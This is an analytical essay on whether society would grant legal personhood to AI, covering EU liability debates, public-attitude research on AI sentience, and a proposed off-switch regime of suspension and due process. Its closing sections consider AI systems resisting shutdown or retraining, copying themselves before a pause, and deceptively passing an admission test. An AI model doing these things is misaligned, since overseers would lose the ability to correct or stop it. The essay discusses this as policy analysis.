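Personhood was a small part of the long list of recommendations in the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution asked the European Commission to consider several ways of handling damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund. The last option, for the long run, was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. The law firm Dentons explained at the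 time that the Commission could decline the request but had to give reasons.

Opponents organised a year later. In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), a Utrecht University law blog. In April, Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts backed it, and UP' Magazine later reported 220 signatories. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said science fiction had distorted Parliament's idea of what robots could do.

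The letter also contained a legal argument. Deleporte (2018), a French lawyer, notes that the signatories considered three existing models for an electronic person and rejected all of them. If the model was a human being, a robot would acquire human rights, which the signatories thought could conflict with the rights of actual humans. They rejected the company and the legal trust because a company needs people to represent and direct it and a trust needs a trustee, while an electronic person was meant for cases where there might be no people behind it.

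The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* raised a more practical problem: the status would shift responsibility from a robot's owner or manufacturer to the robot. The signatories included industry leaders as well as AI researchers, ethicists and health specialists, although manufacturers might be expected to welcome this shift.

Delvaux did not defend the idea strongly. She said in Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that the report only asked the Commission to study such a status. She preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

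In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for two expert groups, one on AI and one on liability for new technologies. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that the AI group, which reported in 2019, recommended attributing liability to existing persons and cautioned against a separate legal personality for AI. The liability group agreed in November 2019, adding that an electronic person would need its own funds for victims to claim against, which would in effect cap liability.

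Parliament then reversed itself. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and that there was no need to give them legal personality. Members proposed instead that operators of high-risk AI systems should have to pay for the harm those systems cause, regardless of fault, and carry insurance. In 2024 the EU also extended its product-liability rules to software.

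The proposal lost support for several reasons, and disbelief in robot minds was probably not the most important. The name "electronic persons" made a liability device sound like a grant of human rights. The experts in the field did not want it, and its supporters had not explained how a robot would get money. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) summarises a related criticism by the Brazilian jurist Avila Negri, that the proposal followed the precedent of company law without considering how companies are embodied. Above all, the 2017 resolution itself listed cheaper ways to compensate victims. Three years later, Parliament chose insurance and dropped the idea of electronic personhood.

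Supporters of the practical view can reply that the idea came too early. The robots of 2017 did not negotiate contracts or hire other robots, so nobody lost business because the law did not recognise them. This is fair, but Argentina has now had a similar argument about AI agents that can do such things. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins quotes Milei's original promise about the new companies: "Human shareholders may participate, but are not required." His government backed away from this within two months. In both places politicians were willing to discuss new legal arrangements for AI but retreated from the idea that no existing person would have to be responsible for it.

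### Who pays when the entity has no money

Arbel and colleagues would avoid that difficulty by giving every AI-run company a human owner. They would still keep limited liability as the default. Under this rule, the Future of Life Institute explains, owners can lose only what they invested, unless they have committed unusual misconduct.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argued in November 2026 that limited liability works badly for AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he reasons that because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, an owner can split one business among a great many of them and put very little money in each. Many entities also run on the same model, so a single defect can make them all fail at once.

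A hypothetical firm uses 1,000 AI agents to keep the books of small businesses. It can place them all in one legal entity that must hold a €5 million reserve, or give each agent its own entity with €1,000 in the bank.

| Invented example | One entity holding €5 million | 1,000 entities holding €1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total money available | €5 million | €1 million |
| One agent's mistake costs a client €400,000 | The client recovers €400,000 | The client recovers €1,000 |
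| A flaw in the shared model makes every agent cost a client €20,000 | Clients recover €5 million out of €20 million | Clients recover €1 million out of €20 million |

Raising the minimum for each entity would not help much. If it rose tenfold, the thousand entities would together hold €10 million, twice as much as the single entity. But the client with the €400,000 loss would recover only €10,000, because the other 999 entities would owe that client nothing.

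The single entity is clearly better for the client with the €400,000 loss, but it does not give anyone enough reason to prevent the shared flaw. Suppose the flaw has a 10% chance of appearing each year, and a check costing €1 million a year would rule it out. The check would save clients an average of €2 million a year, so somebody ought to pay for it. But it would save the owner of the single entity only €500,000 a year and the owner of the thousand only €100,000, so neither would pay for it. The check makes financial sense only to someone liable for most of the €20 million.

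Zucca concludes that the developer should be responsible, because it made the model and can fix it. He compares the present arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells the risk to investors. These lenders must keep at least 5% of the risk, though that rule has a different purpose. He reckons that an AI developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe how carefully the developer had worked, it would have to bear the full harm from the model's defects.

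Ordinary capital rules would not achieve this. Insurance regulators use a 99.5% standard, which requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happened once in 500 years could fall outside such a rule, and a firm that prevented it would get almost no credit.

Zucca's analysis also weakens Salib and Goldstein's argument. A fine deters an AI only up to the value of what it owns, so an AI with €1,000 has very little to lose. Salib and Goldstein have in mind an AI that would accumulate wealth through years of trade, but a legislature would be writing rules for every AI entity, including new ones with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues say they are not dogmatic about limited liability and would drop it if experience showed that owners should pay more. Zucca's reasoning suggests settling owners' liability in the original statute, since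 the experience that showed this might be a very large shared failure.

### Terms a legislature could accept

Zucca does not reject AI personhood outright, and his conditions, together with Europe's experience, suggest what a bill would have to contain. The most important condition is that developers remain liable. Zucca would hold them liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to have enough capital to pay for it. He would also add up liability across all entities under common control, so that developers would gain no advantage by splitting into several entities. These rules would address the fear of blame-shifting that motivated some sponsors of the American bans. *Operational Agency* describes a rival model in which the AI carries insurance and its human creators are liable only for egregious conduct. A bill based on that model would probably be much less likely to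 pass, because developers would escape liability in most cases.

Compulsory insurance would be the easiest condition to explain to voters because drivers know it already, and the European Parliament supported it in 2017 and 2020. Coverage would have to match the size of the possible harm, whatever the number of entities. Insurance works well for isolated accidents, where the premiums of many pay for the losses of a few, but much less well for shared failures, where everyone claims at once. It would therefore have to accompany developer liability and could not replace it.

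Both conditions depend on knowing who owns what. Arbel and colleagues propose a public register of AI-run companies, with disclosed owners and a digital certificate for each company. An agent would have to show a valid credential for every deal, and the other side could check in a fraction of a second whether the agent was authorized to spend, say, up to $10,000.

They expect that the law would eventually have to make this compulsory. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its papers first. Some agents would give false identities, and some customers would prefer not to know. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities for similar reasons.

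The list of rights would have to be short. Salib and Goldstein's core rights are to make contracts, own property and sue over damage. A legislature could include their ban on buying political influence and state expressly that the status carries no right to vote or marry. These limits would answer some of the worry that each right leads to the next, although a later legislature could relax them. AI Frontiers suggests first trying narrow forms of legal status on a small scale, then adjusting or abandoning them. Such a trial would require less commitment from legislators than a permanent law.

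These conditions remove most of what makes a company attractive to investors, which may explain why no legislature has yet passed such a package. If the developer is liable for defects, all of an owner's entities are treated as one and insurance covers the rest, limited liability is worth very little. Personhood would still give an agent a convenient way to hold money and sign contracts, and give victims a clear defendant, but an ordinary company with a human director already does both. A special status would become worth having only if human directors could no longer follow what their agents were doing, or if fines turned out to influence AI systems directly.

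### Who would lobby

Support would come first from people who want to run businesses with as few humans as possible, and from governments, such as Milei's, that hope to attract them. Trowers & Hamlins writes that if such companies unlocked significant new economic activity, the case for recognising them would become "commercially compelling". Company-registration agents and law firms would earn fees from the new form. Some AI safety researchers would support personhood too, for Salib and Goldstein's reasons, and their support could make it look less like a favour to business.

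The opponents who signed the open letter of 2018 ranged from roboticists to Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group. Today the unions, consumer advocates and religious organisations that already oppose AI personhood would probably join them, as would lawyers for accident victims, who prefer to sue defendants that can pay damages. Police forces and tax authorities might share LoPucki's worry about companies that nobody can hold to account.

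Insurers could support or oppose legal personhood for AI. Compulsory cover would bring them customers, but a failure across every copy of a popular model could ruin them, so they would probably ask for a limit on their exposure or a government guarantee.

AI developers would have the most at stake, and their position would depend on who bears liability. A status that moved liability from them to their software would be worth a great deal of money to them. Under Zucca's terms, they would still pay for nearly everything their models did wrong, and most would presumably prefer no new law. A legislature that wanted to pass Zucca's safer version might therefore have to do so over the industry's opposition.

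## The view that people will grant rights to AI they believe can feel

The third view of what society will do depends on people believing that AI can feel, which nobody has to believe to support a legal form for AI-run companies. On this view, people come to see an AI system as sentient, feel concern for it, and press politicians to protect it. Much of the research on this possibility comes from Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at the University of Cambridge, who expects a long dispute rather than consent.

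Even a public that firmly believed AI could feel might settle for a welfare law instead of legal personhood. Laws against cruelty protect animals that remain somebody's property, and a legislature could protect AI the same way, for example by forbidding companies to delete a companion chatbot without warning. Supporters would need to ask for personhood only if they wanted AI systems to own things, go to court or stop belonging to anyone.

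### What makes a machine seem to feel

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, considers what people will believe about AI, not whether they will be right. Those beliefs depend largely on the system's features. People tend to infer minds from faces, voices and behaviour that looks self-directed. Experts are more inclined to ask how a system processes information, because a program trained to imitate humans can copy the signs of pain without having whatever produces pain in a human. The public might therefore grieve for a charming chatbot that experts believe feels nothing, or ignore dull warehouse software that experts worry may be able to feel.

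Emotional bonds could matter as much as appearance. When Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic features, many users reported distress and compared the chatbot to a real partner. People have also held funerals for military robots. Caviola thinks such bonds may lead some users to believe that a companion has real feelings, though he treats this as an open question.

Financial interests could make people more or less willing to believe that AI is sentient. If accepting AI sentience made services more expensive, or meant paying AI for its work, customers and companies would have a reason not to accept it, and Caviola suspects that some of them would not notice their own motive. Companies that sell AI companions have conflicting interests, because customers may pay more for a companion that seems to feel, but the company would lose its product if the companion gained a right to leave.

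Caviola and Ali Ladak of the University of Edinburgh tested several of these influences by asking more than 1,000 Americans to imagine a new colleague called Emma. Caviola described the latest version in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* Participants imagine that it is 2100 and that they have a one-hour video call with Emma, who is friendly and a little shy. They learn that she is an AI only after the call.

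Participants rated the extent to which Emma had real feelings, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they gave a human nearly 100, a chimpanzee slightly less, an ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Each participant read one of six versions of the story, most of which added a detail to the previous one.

| What the story added | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the video call | Just above ChatGPT |
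| All experts agree that she has feelings | Higher, but well below an ant |
| A year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below an ant |
| Her mind is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below an ant |
| A robot body that nobody could tell from a human one | Level with an ant |
| She was a human friend from childhood, until surgeons replaced her brain with chips, neuron by neuron | Above an ant, but closer to it than to a chimpanzee |

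These ratings are very low for somebody who used to be human, and few people would give up much to protect an ant. Expert opinion did not help much either, moving the average by only about five points in an earlier version of the study.

Many participants said that Emma could not feel because she was not biological. Caviola adds that others may think feelings require a soul, or that nothing manufactured can have them. Making chatbots better would not resolve any of these objections. But people are bad at predicting how they will feel about things they have never met, and Caviola thinks opinion could change quickly once something like Emma exists. Responses also varied widely around the averages, with some participants giving Emma high ratings and others staying near zero regardless of the story's details.

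### How many people believe it already

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found in 2024 that about two-thirds of Americans in their study thought ChatGPT might have some degree of consciousness, but the median rating was only 16 out of 100. As Caviola told PRISM, anyone who feels slightly unsure will choose a number a little above zero.

People's views about future AI look unstable. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% thought AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. The survey of AI researchers that critics of the exclusion laws cite also covered 838 members of the US public. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) gives the same median estimates, 25% to 30% by 2034, for both groups together, while Caviola gives the public's median as 50% by 2050 and 90% by the end of the century. If nearly half the public ruled out AI feelings, the typical respondent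 would be unlikely to consider them almost certain by 2100. The samples and questions differed, but the most likely explanation is that many people had no settled view before they were asked.

The public may be becoming more willing to see current technology as conscious, and *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites several recent studies as evidence of this. The surveys that Caviola cites do not show such a trend. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that 24% of Americans thought AI sentience impossible, while Ladak and Caviola's later figure was 44%. The questions were different, so the increase does not prove that scepticism has risen, but it counts somewhat against the view that belief is rising steadily.

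Specialists are currently much more open than the public to the idea that a future computer could be conscious, although the familiar worry is that a gullible public will believe in AI consciousness before experts do. Caviola and the philosopher Brad Saad surveyed 67 specialists, and the median respondent put the chance that a computer could in principle be conscious at 90%. Caviola told PRISM that only about 23% of ordinary people think it possible. He acknowledges that people who study digital minds may be unusually inclined to believe in them, but AI researchers whom his colleagues recruited in a different way gave similar answers.

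Users of companion chatbots are the group most likely to change this. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that 27% of American adults use AI for emotional or social purposes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The gap probably comes from how broadly each survey defined such use.

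Only a minority of these users are strongly attached. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 24% of them said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up between 6% and 7% of all adults. A similar share of Americans, 6%, told YouGov (2026) in the spring that they could definitely or probably have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, while 78% said they definitely could not.

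People can miss a chatbot without thinking that it has feelings. Caviola suggests that some users may regard their companions much as readers regard characters in a novel. *Does neural computation feel like something?* states that people accept AI consciousness more readily after human-like conversations with a chatbot, but a year of imagined friendship barely raised Emma's ratings. Still, Caviola and his colleagues have received a growing number of emails from people asking whether their chatbot has become conscious. In an online guide, the researchers reply that this is quite unlikely, though nobody can rule it out.

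### Sparing a machine that probably feels nothing

People may treat an AI well without first deciding it is sentient. Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Caviola found this in an experiment they first called *Reluctance to Harm AI* and later, with a new sample, *Moral Concern for AI*.

Participants first chatted with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious and able to suffer. They then played a three-round game, pressing a button in each round either to harm the AI or to leave it alone. If they harmed it, they earned an extra five cents, and the AI vividly described its pain and begged them to stop. If they spared it, the AI thanked them. The researchers had told participants that the suffering would be simulated, but also that experts could not rule out that it was real.

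| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 394 | 498 |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Average number of rounds in which they harmed the AI | 1.8 of 3 | 1.4 of 3 |

Most participants in both versions doubted that the AI could suffer. In the first, their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 out of 100 before the game to 15.1 afterwards, despite the AI's pleading. Yet in the later version, people gave up the money in more than half of the rounds. Many explained that harming the AI was simply wrong, or that they did not want to be the kind of person who would do it.

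The researchers ran another condition to check whether participants were reluctant just because they disliked reading the AI's complaints. In this condition, which Caviola described to PRISM, participants saw the same kind of text but learned that somebody had written all of it before the study began, and their reluctance disappeared. Caviola concludes that people hold back when they feel there is "someone there" who responds to them, even if they think this someone is not conscious.

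That reading is plausible, but a prewritten script can neither respond nor suffer, so the extra condition also removed whatever small chance of real pain participants had been allowing for. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of torturing something might reasonably pay five cents to avoid it. The later experiment does not clearly separate this caution from concern about one's own character.

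The average participant in the later version also gave up only about eight cents in total, and people became more willing to do harm when the researchers offered more money. Participants also did not have to weigh harm to the AI against harm to a person. Both versions used models that are now several generations old and communicated only in text. People may be more inclined to spare an AI that has a face and a voice.

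Physical robots seem to produce a similar reaction. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands, in which Marieke Wieringa asked people to shake a robot violently. Participants were more likely to feel guilty if the robot cried or widened its eyes.

This sort of concern could support a law even if most people remained sceptical about AI minds, but the law would probably be about human conduct. Someone who refuses to torment a chatbot because they find such behaviour ugly has a reason to vote for a ban on sadistic games, but no particular reason to let the chatbot open a bank account.

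### From concern to a campaign

Campaigns for AI rights have been tiny. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, but no lasting movement followed. An earlier group, People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, also attracted little support. When American legislators began to ban AI personhood, almost nobody organised to oppose the bans.

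Research on the subject has grown faster than activism. In early 2026 specialists met at several events on AI consciousness and welfare, training programmes offered fellowships in the field, and Caviola launched an initiative called Cambridge Digital Minds. These people could supply a future campaign with arguments and spokespeople. But many of them worry as much about granting rights to machines that feel nothing as about cruelty to machines that feel, and Caviola takes neither side in his published work. He told PRISM that the debate was still fringe and could become a big topic tomorrow or in 50 years.

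Caviola proposes a demanding test of whether people really believe an AI has feelings. They must be willing to give up resources meant for themselves, or for suffering humans, to relieve its apparent pain. The eight-cent sacrifice falls far short of that. A campaign would need supporters who passed the test, because they would have to donate, attend hearings and change their votes.

Pressure on companies might come sooner than pressure on legislators. Caviola imagines customers paying extra for an assurance that their AI companion is well treated, as some shoppers now do for eggs from well-treated hens. Companies could respond cheaply by making the companion look happy. Systems that work in the background and never talk to customers would gain nothing from this, even if they were the ones that suffered. This response could also weaken the case for legislation, since customers whose chatbots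 seemed content would have little to complain about.

### Pigs, dogs and chatbots

The main objection to this view is how people treat farm animals. Most people eat pigs, even though most accept that pigs can feel. If believing that animals can feel reliably led people to grant them rights, animals should have gained far more than limited protection by now.

*What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses the animal case to identify the psychological, social and economic influences on how people see AI. Several of these influences, which Krawczyk summarises in *Conscious AI, what will the world think?*, have little to do with what an animal feels. People respond to a chimpanzee's face and gestures but see bees and ants almost as small machines. They sympathise more with one individual than with a crowd. Dogs and pigs are both intelligent, but people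 keep dogs as pets and pigs as livestock.

AI systems already have roles similar to those of pets and farm animals. A companion with a name and a voice resembles a pet, whereas a thousand copies of a bookkeeping agent are more like farmed chickens. The law protects dogs from cruelty but still lets people buy and sell them, so even an AI that people loved as much as a dog might be protected by a welfare law but remain property.

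Self-interest also affects whether people believe that others can feel. Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" for the conflict between disliking cruelty to animals and eating them. *Meating of the Minds*, by Tan, Bastian and Smillie, describes how meat-eaters seem to relieve this conflict by playing down animals' capacity to think and feel. A company with a million AI workers would have a stronger motive to do this than meat-eaters do, and so might its customers. The animal advocate Leenaert expects society to depend heavily on AI before it is ready to take AI sentience seriously. He predicts a long period in which part of society defends the interests of AI systems and a larger part ignores them, as happens with animals now.

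The comparison with animals has limits. Meat is expensive to replace in people's diets and farming is a large industry, but some protections for AI might cost very little, such as keeping an AI companion's stored memories for a year after its user cancels. A legislature that would never free AI workers might still require this. Governments have passed the cheaper kinds of animal protection, so the animal case gives little reason to think a legislature would refuse.

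Unlike a pig, an AI can speak for itself, and Hoel and Aguirre regard this as a reason to expect one right to lead to another. But speech may be less persuasive from a chatbot than it would be from a pig, because people know that a company made the chatbot and could have made it talk differently. Participants in the harm game mostly took an AI's pleas in fluent English for pretence.

Caviola notes that some chatbots, including ChatGPT, deny having feelings when asked. A developer could equally program one to claim them, whereas farmers have no comparable control over how animals express pain. *Does neural computation feel like something?* argues that the instincts that rightly tell people animals can feel also leave them vulnerable to programs built to exploit those instincts.

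The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* that within a decade or two, some experts and users will probably come to see some AI systems as sentient, while others will see the same systems as ordinary machines. Neither view would be unreasonable. He wants developers to build AI whose appearance matches its real status, and to avoid mass-producing systems whose status experts dispute. Few companies have an incentive to follow the second rule. If companies don't follow it, their product decisions may largely determine how many people believe AI can feel, and firms that fear a rights movement could release blander chatbots.

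### Whether society will divide

Caviola outlines three possible futures. Scepticism could persist, perhaps indefinitely, as people keep raising the standard of proof and companies define sentience in ways that suit them. Acceptance could spread slowly as more people befriend AI systems. Or society could go through a period of confusion and disagreement, with politicians fighting over AI rights as they now fight over abortion.

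Caviola has long considered disagreement the most likely outcome, and he called it his one key prediction in the essay *AI rights will divide us*. The revised version, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, gives reasons to expect the dispute to last: nobody knows how to measure consciousness, people's economic, political and emotional interests conflict, and AI systems behave like humans but work very differently inside. He considers civil conflict conceivable but very unlikely.

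*Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), which Google DeepMind published in June, warns that some people will ascribe consciousness to an AI they love while others find the idea absurd. It recommends continuing public deliberation in the hope of finding policies that both sides can accept for different reasons. Undark's *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) went further, predicting that opinion would split along ideological lines.

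Attachment to chatbots does not yet follow party lines. Among the companion users that Rainie and Husser surveyed, 26% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they would miss their AI conversations a lot, a difference well within the margin of error. Republicans were somewhat more likely to say that AI seemed more reliable or supportive than friends and family (25% to 18%). Republican legislatures passed all four exclusion laws, so if attachment ever led to a demand for rights, that demand could divide the party's voters.

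The people who befriend chatbots and the people who refuse to hurt them may be rather different groups. About 37% of adults under 50 use AI as a companion, compared with roughly 15% of older adults, and one in five people under 30 told YouGov (2026) in June that they had had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot. Men are also slightly more likely than women to use AI as a companion. But in *Moral Concern for AI*, women and older participants were more reluctant to harm the AI. This makes it less certain that today's young users will vote for AI rights in the future.

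Religion may divide people more deeply, because a believer who thinks that only humans have souls will not be persuaded by new evidence about machines. The sponsor of Ohio's bill reasons roughly this way. Caviola told PRISM that whatever the pope said about AI consciousness would probably have a huge effect. Leo XIV has since warned against AI rights, though reportedly because they could obscure human responsibility. It is too soon to know whether Catholics' opinions have changed. Religious traditions may not all have the same influence, and Caviola notes that people in Japan are more inclined to attribute feelings, or even souls, to things that are not alive.

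There is less evidence on differences between countries. Caviola suggests that the United States and China could adopt conflicting policies on how to treat AI, which would make international agreements harder. The closest evidence he cites is a 2008 study, done long before people could hold a conversation with a robot. In it, people in Australia, China and Italy all ranked robots near the bottom for emotion.

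The most obvious problem for the prediction is how legislators have voted. Tennessee's House voted 93 to 2 against AI personhood, which does not suggest a divided society. The public is far more evenly split on whether AI could ever feel, so something must be keeping that disagreement out of politics.

Part of the explanation is that a legislator can think some future machine might suffer and still refuse to make today's software a legal person. Belief in AI sentience may also be too weak to affect how people vote. Caviola himself acknowledges that people could think AI is sentient, and even befriend it, without considering it when they vote. Finally, the parties may not have taken sides yet, just as Republicans and Democrats were not clearly divided on abortion in the early 1970s.

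A split would probably require a more concrete dispute than personhood in general, such as a company's decision to shut down an AI companion that millions of people use. The 6% or 7% of adults who would miss their AI conversations a lot could not have reversed the vote in Tennessee, but they could make the next vote uncomfortable, particularly for Republicans whose own supporters sent some of the angriest letters.

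## The view that people would accept it if their own control were secured

On the fourth view of what society will do, many people oppose AI personhood because they expect to lose control to machines, and they would accept it if something removed that fear. This view rests on the possibility that both voters who love a chatbot and voters who fear one would accept an AI person that humans could always switch off.

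Some evidence suggests that people would rather protect AI than give it autonomy. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked American adults and AI researchers how an AI should be treated if they were confident that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. Strong majorities in both groups wanted to hold such an AI accountable for its actions, and more people agreed than disagreed that the law should protect it. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, and rights over computing resources. Among the public, 59% thought that an AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than one without, and 14% disagreed. Convincing people that AI can feel might therefore make them want more control over it.

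### Three kinds of control

People who promise "human control" may be offering a legal guarantee, a personal choice or psychological reassurance. Each would lead to a different prediction about consent.

| Kind of control | What people would get | When support for AI personhood should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Legal guarantee | A law that lets humans override any AI and switch it off | When a bill includes an off-switch that people believe will work |
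| Personal choice | The right to refuse AI in their own lives, or to adjust how it treats them | When people can opt out, even if AI persons operate freely elsewhere |
| Psychological reassurance | A reminder that they still run their own lives | After the reminder, even though the bill has not changed |

A person can have one kind of control without the others. For example, a government's power to switch off an AI doesn't give a patient the choice of a human doctor. *Rethinking personhood and agency* points out that people can feel in control when they are not, and can also not feel in control when their own actions matter most. A company could exploit the false feeling of control by giving customers an attractive menu of settings while making every important decision itself.

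The three would also produce consent that lasts for different lengths of time. A legal guarantee gives people a reason to agree for as long as the law stands, whereas the effect of a reminder might wear off before polling day. If reassurance alone could win a referendum, opponents could probably reverse the result with equally effective advertising.

### A right to exist that allows a pause

Alexander and Simon have worked out the legal guarantee in the most detail. They ask what American law should do if someone builds an AI that qualifies as a natural person. They do not recommend building one, and they describe a ban on such systems as a possible plan A and their own proposal as plan B.

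The problem hardly arises for juristic persons. A state that creates a company can dissolve it, and Alexander and Simon treat this power as an existing off-switch. But dissolving a company does not stop its software. To give the public a working off-switch, a bill for AI-run companies would also have to let somebody cut off the computing power.

A natural person has rights that no state may revoke. Alexander and Simon assume that an AI that is a natural person would have a right to continued existence, much as humans have a right to life. This right would protect the AI from permanent deletion and loss of identity. Humans also have a right to have their governments protect them from being killed, including by AI. The two rights would conflict if an AI person were dangerous.

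Courts deal with such conflicts by balancing rights. They ask whether a restriction on one party serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone else, and whether it is proportionate. A proportionate restriction must, among other things, be the mildest one that achieves that aim. In *Von Hannover v. Germany*, the European Court of Human Rights put a public figure's privacy ahead of a newspaper's freedom to publish because the news had little public value.

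Because of this last requirement, Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a "kill-switch". An off-switch suspends the AI and stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, so that it can resume where it stopped. They argue that suspension restricts the AI's liberty but not its right to exist. Courts already let governments restrict human liberty through quarantine, pretrial detention and compulsory psychiatric care. A suspended AI would arguably lose less than a human detainee, since it would not experience the suspension or age during it.

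Deletion is much harder to justify. If the danger is only predicted and a pause would prevent it, deletion is not the mildest measure available. Even after a proven crime, Alexander and Simon would hold deletion to the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries have abolished.

They answer the worry about expense by pointing to Anthropic, which has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that a company can afford to store weights. It is weaker evidence that a government could afford to store AI persons, because thousands of agents can run on the same weights, and each may have its own memories that the government would also have to store.

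### What due process would require

A government that suspends a person must follow a fair procedure. American courts decide how much procedure is necessary with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. Judges weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how far extra safeguards would help, and what the government needs to achieve.

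If an AI person ran a city's water supply and began to hide some of its activity, the test would probably let the government suspend the AI at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A pause of a few days would do the AI little harm, engineers could reverse a mistaken pause, and the possible harm to the city would be very large. The test would probably not allow immediate deletion, because no later hearing could correct a mistake.

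Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted AI, which would not itself be a person, should watch AI persons for published signs of danger and suspend any that show them. They suggest using Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's design for a highly intelligent system with few goals of its own and little power to act. AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they noticed dangerous goals developing. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended AI. Since the suspended AI would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would speak for it, and the government would keep a register of these agents.

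The board would review each suspension at regular intervals, because one that never ended would amount to deletion. Alexander and Simon think the government might have to justify every extension, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the AI safe without harming its autonomy. They suggest the government might also have to fund research each year into returning suspended AI persons to society. Voters who accepted AI personhood because it came with an off-switch might not expect to pay for rehabilitating dangerous AI.

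They expect the most controversy over suspending an AI for something it has not yet done. American law offers some precedents, including no-fly lists and software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Few would help win support for the proposal, because people have long disputed their fairness. Compulsory psychiatric commitment is a better model. The Supreme Court requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a state can impose it, and a legislature could write the same standard into a law on AI.

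### Why opponents are not reassured

Bengio himself thinks AI rights would be a huge mistake. He told the Guardian that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", in an interview quoted by *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, a post from Alexander and Simon's research group. Alexander and Simon name three others who have recently voiced the same concern: Harari; Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division; and the physicist Max Tegmark, who coordinated the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Tegmark and Harari spoke together at Davos in January 2026, and Alexander and Simon list the session under a remark that giving robots rights first and building superintelligent machines afterwards would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done".

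*Thanks to Rights-Balancing* replies that states imprison human beings, who have full legal rights, so rights for AI would not forbid a shutdown. This seems legally correct, and it means Bengio's sentence is too strong as worded. But the underlying worry remains, because humans would have to give reasons for suspending an AI and the decision could be appealed, which would leave them with less power than they have now.

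Most voters would probably expect human control to mean that people make the decisions, but in Alexander and Simon's procedure, an AI operates the switch, AI persons sit on the board that reviews its use, and the government has to keep proving its case. A court could order engineers to restart a system that they still considered dangerous. Alexander and Simon accept that each AI person would still pose some risk, including the risk of becoming dangerous again after its release. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving humans the final vote, but the AI persons might then consider the procedure unfair, and the procedure relies partly on their cooperation.

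Copying also makes suspension less useful. If an AI copied itself before the pause, the authorities would have to find every copy, and each copy might claim to be a separate person with its own right to a hearing. Alexander and Simon would limit natural personhood to systems with a persistent identity. They think this may be easiest to certify in a robot that does all its thinking on its own hardware and that nobody can back up. Such a robot couldn't copy itself, but suspending it would be riskier because a hardware fault could destroy the only version.

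No legal guarantee can stop an AI that is able and willing to ignore it. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing* concedes that if future robots decided to kill humans, laws could do little about it. Alexander and Simon answer that an AI that expects to wake up again has less reason to resist than one that expects deletion, which resembles Salib and Goldstein's argument for contract rights. Alexander and Simon compare dealing with the first kind of AI to arresting a suspect who cooperates, which takes more paperwork than defusing a minefield but is much safer.

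That argument is weaker if the AI expects to be changed before it resumes. Alexander and Simon would let courts order retraining, as courts can order psychiatric treatment. An AI that cared about its present goals might see retraining as almost as bad as deletion, because the retrained system would pursue other goals. They want courts to examine such treatment very closely and to prefer methods closer to education than to brainwashing, but nobody has shown that engineers could reliably tell the two apart in a machine.

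They also suggest that only an AI with a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises should qualify as a natural person. An AI that nobody could align with human values would probably remain an object, and humans could delete it without a hearing. This makes the proposal much safer than it first sounds, if the admission test works. A deceptive AI that passed the test would gain legal protection against the people trying to stop it, so a voter who shares Bengio's fears could rely on the guarantee only to the extent that the test is reliable.

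The guarantee would also have to survive later politics. AI persons would have an interest in narrowing the grounds for suspension, and they or their human supporters might campaign to do so. Hoel and Aguirre predict that each right will help AI to gain the next, and their prediction applies to the off-switch too. An off-switch written into a constitution would be safer from such pressure than one in an ordinary statute.

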